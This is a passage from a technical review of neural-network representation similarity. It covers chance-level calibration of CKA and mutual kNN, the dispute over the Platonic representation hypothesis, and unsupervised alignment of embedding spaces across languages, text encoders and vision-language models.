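A similarity score of 0.5 means little unless we know what score unrelated representations would get. For several measures, this chance level is well above zero and depends on the size of the models. Gröger and colleagues attribute this to the models' width and depth.

Suppose X and Y are independent, and each neuron has unit variance and is uncorrelated with the others in its model. The covariance between a neuron in X and one in Y is zero in theory, but in a sample of n inputs its average square is 1/(n − 1). There are d_x·d_y such pairs of neurons, so the expected sum of squared covariances is

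d_x·d_y / (n − 1).

This sum is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant that cancels. The denominator also grows with width, but more slowly. If both models have width d and the number of inputs n is much larger than d, the denominator is about d, so the CKA expected by chance is about d/n. With fewer inputs, it is closer to d/(n + d). Two unrelated sets of random vectors with 4,096 dimensions therefore have a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,024 inputs. Random vectors with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so any two such sets have nearly the same table of dot products.

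Shi and colleagues give the exact chance level of CKA as the geometric mean of the two representations' effective dimensions, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. The effective dimension equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and is lower if a few dominate. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than there are neurons, so their effective dimension is well below the neuron count. Two layers that each have an effective dimension of 50 would have a chance CKA of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs.

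Width also inflates scores between related models. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of representations that share part of their signal and have a fixed true CKA below 1. They proved that the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows if the number of inputs stays the same.

This problem affects some measures more than others. For mutual kNN, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being a neighbour in an unrelated model, whatever the width. With k = 10 and n = 1,024 inputs, the chance level is just under 0.01. In simulations, the chance level of RSA also stayed near zero, and that of SVCCA hardly changed with width. The chance level of mean CCA peaked where the width was about equal to the number of inputs and then declined.

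Depth matters because researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. Even if the models' representations are unrelated, the highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144. The increase is gradual because the upper bound that Gröger and colleagues derive grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. But deeper models are often wider too, so both effects tend to raise the scores of larger models.

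### Calibrating against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring the chance level directly. Their procedure works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score to be reported. If this is the maximum over all pairs of layers, compute that maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each of the other model's inputs is matched with a random one. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
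3. Recompute the whole summary on the shuffled data, including any search for the best layers. Repeat this K times with new shuffles; the paper recommends at least 200.
4. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the observed one, and take a high quantile as the threshold τ. With K = 200 and a 5% significance level, τ is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
5. Set the calibrated score to (observed − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if the observed score is below τ.

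With a threshold of 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling works because it destroys the correspondence between the models' inputs but leaves each model's width and internal geometry intact. The search over layers has to be repeated for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, the result was still inflated.

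In simulations with unrelated representations, the procedure detected similarity no more than 5% of the time, as intended. Its results also closely matched those of an existing formula for removing the bias from CKA. The 5% limit is guaranteed only if the inputs are interchangeable under the hypothesis that the representations are unrelated. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, the shuffling must account for the groups.

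Calibration makes a score's zero point meaningful, but it doesn't make scores from different models fully comparable. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold for a maximum over layers lies near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which need not be the pair with the highest observed score. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.35. The calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.38, which reverses the order, perhaps only because one of the large pair's layers has a high effective dimension. Mutual kNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers. Debiased CKA also avoids it because its expected value under shuffling is zero. This matters for the Platonic hypothesis because calibration removes much of the upward trend in CKA but leaves the trend in mutual kNN.

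### Testing the measures

Calibration shows whether a score exceeds chance, but not whether the measure responds to differences that matter. To test this, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different starting weights and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another copy. A good measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. However, the gap was specific to that kind of network, and all the measures passed a similar test on transformers.

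Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for and disregard changes that don't. They tested this on BERT, a language model, and found that PWCCA and CKA each failed one of these requirements. PWCCA rated the seventh layers of two runs with different seeds as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA handled that comparison well, but it hardly reacted when the researchers deleted principal components from the last layer, starting with the smallest. The CKA distance exceeded the usual distance between seeds only after they had removed 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance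 exceeded its own usual distance between seeds after they had removed about 85% of the components, and PWCCA did so after about 55%.

Ding and colleagues then measured how well each distance tracked differences in function. They took the best-performing representation in a collection as a reference. For each of the others, they measured its distance from the reference and how much less accurate it was, and they computed the rank correlation between these two quantities.

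| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

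Procrustes was the most consistent measure, although it came first on only one of these tests. The third row also gives a reason to doubt that a good measure should disregard the seed. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had similar accuracy on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the difficult ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds reflected real differences. No measure was much use in the last two rows. Two models can therefore have similar representations of familiar inputs and still differ in how they handle unfamiliar ones.

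*ReSi*, a larger benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether representational differences track differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four rely on differences that the researchers built in. For example, they trained groups of models on data in which an artificial feature gave away the correct label to varying degrees, then checked whether models were more alike within groups than between them. Differences in predictions can mislead because they may come from the final classifier rather than the representation, while built-in differences are informative only if training made the groups differ as intended. *ReSi* concludes that similarity has no general ground truth, so a measure can be good for one purpose and poor for another.

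### What a single score can establish

If two models have a linear CKA of 0.9, well above the threshold computed from shuffled data, they arrange the tested inputs similarly along their highest-variance directions. They may still have different features, because a rotation can mix features without changing the score. Determining whether similarity is growing requires a series of models with comparable chance levels.

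The link between representational similarity and behaviour is weak in both directions. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. But representations can differ even when outputs match, as Braun and colleagues' elephant example showed. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) used stitching, which feeds one network's early layers into another's late layers through a small trained map. They stitched an image classifier to itself and trained the map to lower the CKA between its input and output while preserving the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the average between separately trained networks of a similar type, after stitching, was 0.92. Conversely, an arbitrary rotation of the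 activations would leave CKA at exactly 1, but the later layers could generally no longer use them.

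## The Platonic representation hypothesis and its tests on trained models

Huh and colleagues use "a shared statistical model of reality" to mean a representation of the joint distribution of the events that generate a model's data. If networks are converging on one, a language model that has never processed an image should arrange captions much as a vision model arranges the corresponding photographs, and the two arrangements should become more similar as both models improve. Most of the 2026 dispute is about how to test that prediction.

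### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues think that training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ, because each task rules out some representations. Predicting the next word of internet text counts as many tasks at once.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also predicts that the representations of larger models will differ less. Suppose one representation is best for a given objective. Two small models may be unable to express it and learn different approximations, whereas two large models may both learn it, even if their architectures differ.

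However, a large model can also fit the same data in many complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that networks still tend towards simple solutions, even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and suggest that this bias grows with model size.

The simplicity bias probably has to explain more of the convergence than the other two pressures. Tasks constrain a model's outputs, but Roeder and colleagues proved that even identical outputs determine the last representation only up to a linear map, which can change distances. More tasks can therefore shrink the set of adequate models without removing this ambiguity. A preference for simple solutions could remove it, as small weights do in the two-layer linear networks studied by Braun and colleagues, but nobody has proved this for large models.

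### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, using mutual kNN with k = 10. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. A model solved a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's score. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. But 49 of the 78 models shared the same small architecture and training loss. These 49 differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic, so competence and training data varied together.

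The better-known test compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision models were transformers trained to classify images, to fill in missing patches, to represent images without labels (DINOv2) or to match images with captions (CLIP). The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The researchers averaged each language model's activations over the words of a caption, computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers, and reported the highest score.

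Agreement rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted web text. It was highest for CLIP, and lower for versions of CLIP fine-tuned to classify images. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. The top score of 0.16 means that the two models shared, on average, 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance.

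These results depend on the choice of method. When Huh and colleagues used only the activations at a caption's last token, they found no strong signal. Their early attempts with CKA showed a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but it leaves a gap between the hypothesis and the evidence, because all the similarities match in their idealised proof, while neighbour overlap measures only whether the closest items do.

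*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong agreement plus noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain. In a preliminary test, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement, as one would expect if the information missing from captions were part of the problem. Robotics had shown no comparable convergence. The paper also acknowledged that models might be converging partly because developers often try to imitate human abilities and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

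### Correcting for model size

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 1,024 items with 204 pairs of vision and language models, and used shuffled pairings to correct for the higher chance scores of wide and deep models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance but stayed near 0.85 for mutual kNN.

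A version of CKA that responds mainly to distances between nearby items showed no agreement above chance, so the convergence does not extend even to the distances between neighbours. Results for video encoders were similar, although neighbour overlap rose clearly with language-model size only for the two largest encoders.

Gröger and colleagues call their "Aristotelian" hypothesis a refinement of the Platonic one, because two models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. The original evidence still holds after their correction, because it came from neighbour overlap. But their result removes a reason to believe the stronger claim about global geometry.

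Shi and colleagues doubt that it removes even that, because calibrating a maximum over layers, as Gröger and colleagues did, can itself erase or reverse a trend. Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between language-model size and CKA in four model families, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Language-model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
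| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level of any pair of layers grew at least as fast as the raw score. When the researchers instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

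Their evidence doesn't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons covered three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The researchers had also predicted that calibration would weaken the Pythia trend by a margin they set in advance, and it did not.

More troublingly, the trend in BLOOMZ models depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues capped the largest activations before scaling each vector to length 1, because transformers produce a few extreme values that can dominate the distances. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the chance level, the trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN with capping, but −1.00 and −0.92 with scaling alone. Capping is reasonable, but a trend that changes sign without it is fragile, whether measured by CKA or mutual kNN.

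### From a thousand items to 15 million

Another problem with the original test is that its collection has only 1,024 items, so an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. Two models may pick the same photograph of a car simply because the collection contains no other. With a million items, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

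*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by enlarging the collection. With DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million, and at k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When k was instead set to 1% of the collection size, agreement was stable.

Overlap between models of the same modality fell by at most half over a range in which the cross-modal overlap at k = 1 fell about fiftyfold. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, reselected the best layers at each size, and tried other models. In addition, they had a model rewrite the captions of a million images at about 500 words each. The longer captions raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

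A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could point out that 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. The researchers answer that identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score above chance shows only partial agreement. They also reinterpret the finding of Gröger and colleagues, arguing that the supposedly local agreement is rather coarse because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection.

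Shi and colleagues reply that the overlap falls at least partly because a fixed number of nearest neighbors, k, covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so the measure compares models at a finer scale. They enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 and found that each doubling reduced the overlap by about a third for typical vision–language pairs, about 14% for pairs of vision models, and under 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed. For unrelated models, each doubling would halve the overlap.

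The two sets of results are compatible. The change of scale explains why the score can fall, but not why it falls so much faster between modalities than within one. That difference is good evidence that vision and language models arrange close neighbours differently.

The link with capability also depends on scale. With a million items, stronger language models no longer agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did at k = n/100. The improvement Huh and colleagues found was therefore in coarse agreement.

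Agreement between language and vision models may also have levelled off. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the original test to 55 language models and checked whether the old trend predicted the agreement of newer ones. When capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average. On tests closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued. The best defence of the hypothesis is that the vision model stayed the same while the language models improved, which can itself limit agreement. All four sizes of DINOv2 showed the same levelling off, but nobody has yet scaled the language and vision models together in this test.

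### What vision and language models share

The same researchers examined what kind of agreement remains using ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with captions of up to 500 words. They used the agreement between two vision models as a realistic ceiling for the agreement between vision and language models. Cross-modal CKA reached 83–92% of this ceiling, while RSA, which depends on the order of all the distances, reached only 51–58%. More detailed captions increased agreement up to about 100–250 words and then made little difference, so detail missing from the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap.

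Most of the agreement lay in a few broad directions. RSA between one vision model and one language model was 0.75 when the researchers kept only each model's three leading principal components, and 0.55 when they kept all components. The remaining components contain more than noise, because models of the same modality still agree when they are included. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

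One of their results fits this summary less well. When they compared only images within the same class, cross-modal RSA reached 77–85% of its ceiling, a higher share than for the whole collection, so the disagreement does not simply grow as distinctions become finer.

### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Unlike mutual kNN, CKA covers the whole collection and depends on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that either difference could explain the contrast between the two measures.

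Separating them required a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. The test counted the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability.

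They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared neighbour or link counted for less if the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the lengths in the two models, each relative to that model's typical long distance. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement retained | Tree agreement retained |
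|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalises every mismatch more heavily. The rise with capability also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on the relations between items, both locally and globally, but much less on distances. They found the same pattern for video and text.

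Shi and colleagues object that the tree is a less global measure than it seems, because it always links each item to its nearest neighbour. One can build the tree by adding links from shortest to longest and skipping any that would close a loop. An item has no links before its shortest one is considered, so that link cannot close a loop and is always added.

In their experiments, such links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly mutual kNN with k = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap. The other 12% connect separate groups of items, so they are the real test of global structure. In at least 93% of model pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance. Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number rises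 with model size, so the results support some global similarity but not yet global convergence.

A weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis could still hold if models ranked all distances in the same order but stretched them differently. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting an increasing curve from one model's squared distances to the other's. Compared with a straight line, the best curve typically explained only an additional 0.1% or so of the discrepancy, or less. Vision and language models therefore differ in which pairs of items are further apart, as well as by how much.

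### Shared attributes as an explanation

None of this explains why models should agree on neighbours at all. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that what models share is a set of facts about which objects have which attributes. In their account, a model represents an item x as

f(x) = A(z(x) ⊙ m(x)) + noise.

Here z(x) is a list of ones and zeros that marks which few attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. The strengths m(x) and the attribute directions, which are the columns of A, vary between models. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

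If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, two items have a large dot product only if they share many attributes. Close neighbours are then roughly the same across models, because the models share z. Distances can still differ, because one model may give snow more weight than another. Gröger and colleagues reported this combination.

Bangachev and colleagues tested the account by training sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse latents than between the original representations, especially across modalities. In a separate test on single words, text models' representations were more alike for common words than for rare ones. The shortfall in similarity was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if more training examples averaged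 out noise.

They offer this as an alternative to the explanation Huh and colleagues favour, which is based on co-occurrence statistics. Those statistics may differ between datasets, and a table of them for billions of items may not fit into a few thousand dimensions. It is also unclear why language models, which are not trained contrastively, should learn such a table.

The experiments fit the account but do not rule out other explanations. A sparse code discards small variations, which might raise the overlap even if models shared no list of attributes. Noise cannot explain the whole gap between modalities, because models of the same modality agree on much of the detail that vision and language models arrange differently. On this account, those differences would have to come from the strengths and directions. The largest model tested had four billion parameters.

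### Whether agreement shows shared content

Even perfect agreement between models would leave open the philosophical question of what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. The state might represent "dog", in which case responding to the horse is an error, or it might represent "dog or horse in poor light", in which case there is no error. The correlation alone does not determine which is correct. Two models whose states respond to the same inputs would share this ambiguity, so comparing them does not resolve it.

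Many philosophers answer Fodor by saying that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Some hold that only evolution can establish that function, which would exclude neural networks, but Nicholas Shea accepts that learning can too. On his view, to show what a model represents, researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry the content, trace how later parts of the model use them, and show how they contribute to success or failure at a task. Similarity scores provide none of this evidence, though research on circuits might.

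The objection applies to the claim that models are recovering the structure of reality. Huh and colleagues encourage that reading when they compare their hypothesis to the view that science converges on truth. But their mathematical argument does not require this claim, because an "event" in it can be anything that indexes observations and needs no further physical meaning. The narrower claim, that models learn the same statistics of their data, can be judged by the measurements without solving Fodor's problem.

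*The Concept of Representation in ML* also treats the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical case of the disjunction problem. That comparison is doubtful, because chance similarity between wide models shrinks as researchers test more inputs, whereas the ambiguity Fodor described would remain even with unlimited data.

### Agreement and dispute

The studies agree that separately trained vision and language models share a coarse semantic structure. Both group items of the same broad category together far more often than chance would predict. This coarse agreement also rose with capability among the language models that Huh and colleagues tested, at least with their preprocessing.

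Fine-grained convergence is disputed, and the present evidence is mostly against it, because cross-modal agreement falls much faster than same-modality agreement as the collection grows. Global convergence is disputed because the trend in CKA depends on the choice of layers, calibration and preprocessing. A better test would let vision and language models improve together, fix the layers in advance, and report the trend at several values of k/n alongside a same-modality baseline.

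## Aligning embedding spaces without matched examples

The comparisons of vision and language models so far relied on knowing which caption belongs to which photograph. In a harder test, an algorithm receives one cloud of points for the photographs and another for the captions, and has to match the points using only the shapes of the clouds. It can succeed only if the shapes are similar and distinctive enough to determine the matches.

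Suppose one model places "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "cat" and "airplane" 5 apart, and "dog" and "airplane" 6 apart. A second model has three unlabelled points p, q and r, with distances of 2.1 between q and r, 5.1 between p and r, and 5.8 between p and q. If "airplane" is p, "dog" is q and "cat" is r, the squared differences between corresponding distances add up to 0.06. Swapping "cat" and "dog" raises the total to 1.46, so the first matching is better. But if "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "airplane" in both models, no algorithm could choose between the two matchings using the distances alone.

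The best matching is also hard to find. Ten items can be matched in 3.6 million ways, and each additional item multiplies that number. If an algorithm fails to align two spaces, their shapes may differ, or the algorithm may just have missed the best matching.

### Word vectors in two languages

The problem first arose in translation. A word vector is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a word based on the words that occur around it. In 2013, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever noticed that word vectors are arranged similarly in different languages, even in English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known translations to fit a linear map from one language's vectors to the other's, then translated more words by mapping each word's vector and finding the nearest vector in the other language. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2017) reports that neural networks did no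 better than this linear map, and that later researchers improved it by allowing only rotations and reflections, which makes it a Procrustes map.

Conneau and colleagues then did without the dictionary. They trained a discriminator network to distinguish mapped English vectors from real Italian ones, while training the map to make the two indistinguishable. This adversarial training gave a rough alignment. To refine it, they took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages, treated them as a dictionary, and computed the best Procrustes map for it. They also corrected for "hubs", vectors that are close to many others. The method translated 66.2% of English test words correctly into Italian, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

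This success fits Huh and colleagues' argument about co-occurrence, which uses pointwise mutual information. Conneau and colleagues cite a proof that a standard way of training word vectors amounts to factorising a table of this quantity. If words and their translations occur in similar contexts, the two languages' tables are similar too.

The method is less reliable for other languages. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) compares the method with a simple alternative that uses words spelled identically in both languages as a starting dictionary, and measures how much the two languages' networks of nearest neighbours differ.

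| Language pair | Correct with no dictionary | Correct with identical words | Difference between neighbour networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |

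The unsupervised method also did much worse when the two languages' texts came from different domains, or when different algorithms produced the vectors. A Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words did not help. Even for English and Spanish, the neighbour networks of common nouns and their translations had exactly the same structure in only one of ten samples.

Differences in shape explain only part of these failures. For the three pairs on which the unsupervised method failed, starting from words spelled identically in both languages produced a map that translated 28–43% of the test words, so a useful map existed and the algorithm did not find it. With a different random seed, the unsupervised method did as well on these pairs as on Turkish in about one run in ten. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, likewise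 traced failures on pairs such as English–Japanese to a starting alignment too poor for refinement to improve.

### vec2vec

Most common words have a counterpart in another language, but two collections of sentences may have no sentence in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this harder case with vec2vec, a network that translates one text encoder's embeddings into another's. A text encoder is a model that turns a whole passage into one vector, its embedding.

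An adapter A₁ maps an embedding x from the first encoder into a shared space. A network T, the same for both encoders, processes the result, and an output adapter B₂ maps it into the second encoder's space:

F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))).

F₂ translates in the other direction. Jha and colleagues trained both on a million embeddings from each encoder, computed from different passages, with four kinds of loss:

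- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and to tell the two encoders apart in the shared space. The translator learns to prevent both.
- **Reconstruction.** An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** Translating an embedding and then translating it back should also return the original, so F₂(F₁(x)) ≈ x.
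- **Vector space preservation.** Translation should preserve the dot products between embeddings.

A translator could satisfy the adversarial loss by producing embeddings with the right overall distribution but matching them to the wrong passages. Cycle consistency would not prevent this if F₂ reversed the error. Preserving dot products helps because most such mismatches change which passages have similar embeddings. Removing any one of the dot-product loss, cycle consistency or the discriminators in the shared space reduced accuracy for one pair of encoders from 91% to zero.

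To score a translation, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage. These are some of the results:

| Translation | Mean cosine with the true embedding | Correct match | Correct match without translating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0% |
| Granite → GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0% |
| GTE → GTR | 0.75 | 91% | 0% |
| GTR → E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0% |
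| E5 → GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0% |
| GTE → E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 100% |
| Stella → GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP → Granite | 0.74 | 72% | not applicable |
| Granite → CLIP | 0.78 | 35% | not applicable |
| GTE → CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | not applicable |

The matching accuracies are more informative than the cosines. For Granite and GTE, a baseline that matched almost nothing correctly still reached a mean cosine of 0.85, so 0.87 is weak evidence by itself. The pairs among GTE, E5 and Stella are also weak evidence, because all three encoders are built on BERT and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. The main evidence comes from the 14 pairs of text encoders built on different base models, where accuracy ranged from 82% to 100%.

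Accuracy was lower for CLIP, which was also trained on images, and for passages unlike the Wikipedia text used to train vec2vec. Across the same 14 pairs, accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% on 800 tweets but from 1% to 60% on medical records. Adversarial training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, retested vec2vec on ten pairs of text encoders and averaged over runs. On average, 41% of the candidates were closer to the translated embedding than the correct one was, compared with 50% for random guessing.

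### A near-rotation is enough

That instability comes from the training method, since a much simpler one works more reliably on the same encoders. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial network with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Centre each encoder's embeddings on zero and scale them to length 1.
2. Group each encoder's embeddings separately into 20 clusters, and match the cluster centres by comparing their tables of pairwise similarities. Repeat this 30 times, because single attempts often go wrong.
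3. Describe every passage by its similarities to the matched centres. These descriptions are comparable across encoders.
4. Pair each passage with the average of the 50 passages from the other encoder whose descriptions are most similar, and fit a Procrustes map to these approximate pairs.
5. Apply the map, find new and better pairs, and refit.

Clusters work as landmarks because two collections of text can cover the same themes without sharing a sentence. Matching 20 centres also takes a far smaller search than matching thousands of passages. Accuracy was at least 96% for all 20 pairs of text encoders, including those on which vec2vec did worst. A run used 60,000 passages and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU. In the rare failures, between GTR and GTE, accuracy was still about 90%.

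The linear result is also stronger evidence that the encoders produce similarly shaped clouds. A flexible network can bend one cloud into the shape of another, but a rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it works only if the shapes are already similar. Roeder and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee this similarity, even for models with identical predictions. A translated embedding is usually closer to its counterpart than to any other candidate, but the shapes are not identical. After centring, the mean cosine between translated and true embeddings was only 0.49–0.71.

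The evidence therefore shows that the encoders share the relations between passages. They need not share features, which a rotation can mix. They also need not share computations, because the method compares only final embeddings, which two encoders could reach by different steps. Text encoders are also especially likely to agree because their developers train them all to place passages with similar meanings close together.

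Jha and colleagues present their results as support for a "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis", which says that models with the same objective and modality converge on a space that can be found without matched examples. The main experiments are evidence that the embedding spaces of five text encoders, with 109 to 278 million parameters, are similar. They are not evidence of convergence, because they did not test whether larger or better encoders are easier to align.

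### Matching images with text

Vision and language models have less in common. To make the problem easier, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, used averages for ten classes, such as cats or trucks. For each class, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many images and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several descriptions. They then tried every possible matching of the ten image averages with the ten text averages and chose the one that best preserved distances, as in the example with the cat, the dog and the airplane.

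Most models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The vision model DINOv2 did best, with up to 80% of classes correct on one image collection and 100% on another. The pretraining method affected accuracy more than model size did, which gives little support to the idea that scale drives the agreement.

Averaging by class requires knowing which images belong together, but not the names of the classes. When the researchers grouped the images by automatic clustering instead of labels, the best accuracy on the first collection was 51%. For larger problems, they used the known correspondence to select classes on which the two models agreed. Matching was often accurate with fewer than 40 of these classes but got worse with more. The results therefore show that blind matching can work for some sets of classes, but don't establish that it works for an arbitrary set.

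Some of the agreement doesn't depend on learning. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the correct pairing of images and captions by increasing amounts, and the measured similarity fell steadily. It also fell for raw pixel values and for untrained vision networks, although the untrained networks had lower similarity than trained ones. Images of related things often have similar colours, such as the green background in photographs of farm animals, and an untrained network roughly preserves distances between images.

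*Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* extended blind matching from class averages to individual images and captions. Its method, GeoWarP, starts by matching cluster centres, as mini-vec2vec does, but with a better search algorithm. It then alternates between finding the best one-to-one matching under the current rotation and the best rotation for that matching. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (Grave, Joulin and Berthet, 2018) had already found this alternating approach more accurate than adversarial training for translating words.

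GeoWarP learned its map from the images in one half of a captioned collection and the captions in the other half, so no image's own caption was present. In tests on 40,504 new images, averaged over 21 pairs of vision and language models, 15.4% of captions were closer to an image than its own caption was, compared with 22.3% for mini-vec2vec and 50% by chance. That still leaves about 6,200 wrong captions ahead of the right one, compared with about 24 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs. When the captions came from a different dataset, GeoWarP's average rose only to 23.6%, so the method does not depend on the images and captions coming from similar halves of one collection.

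The map does capture broad categories. With one pair of models, it assigned 69% of images to the correct one of ten classes, although the alignment used no class labels.

### Why the match is coarse

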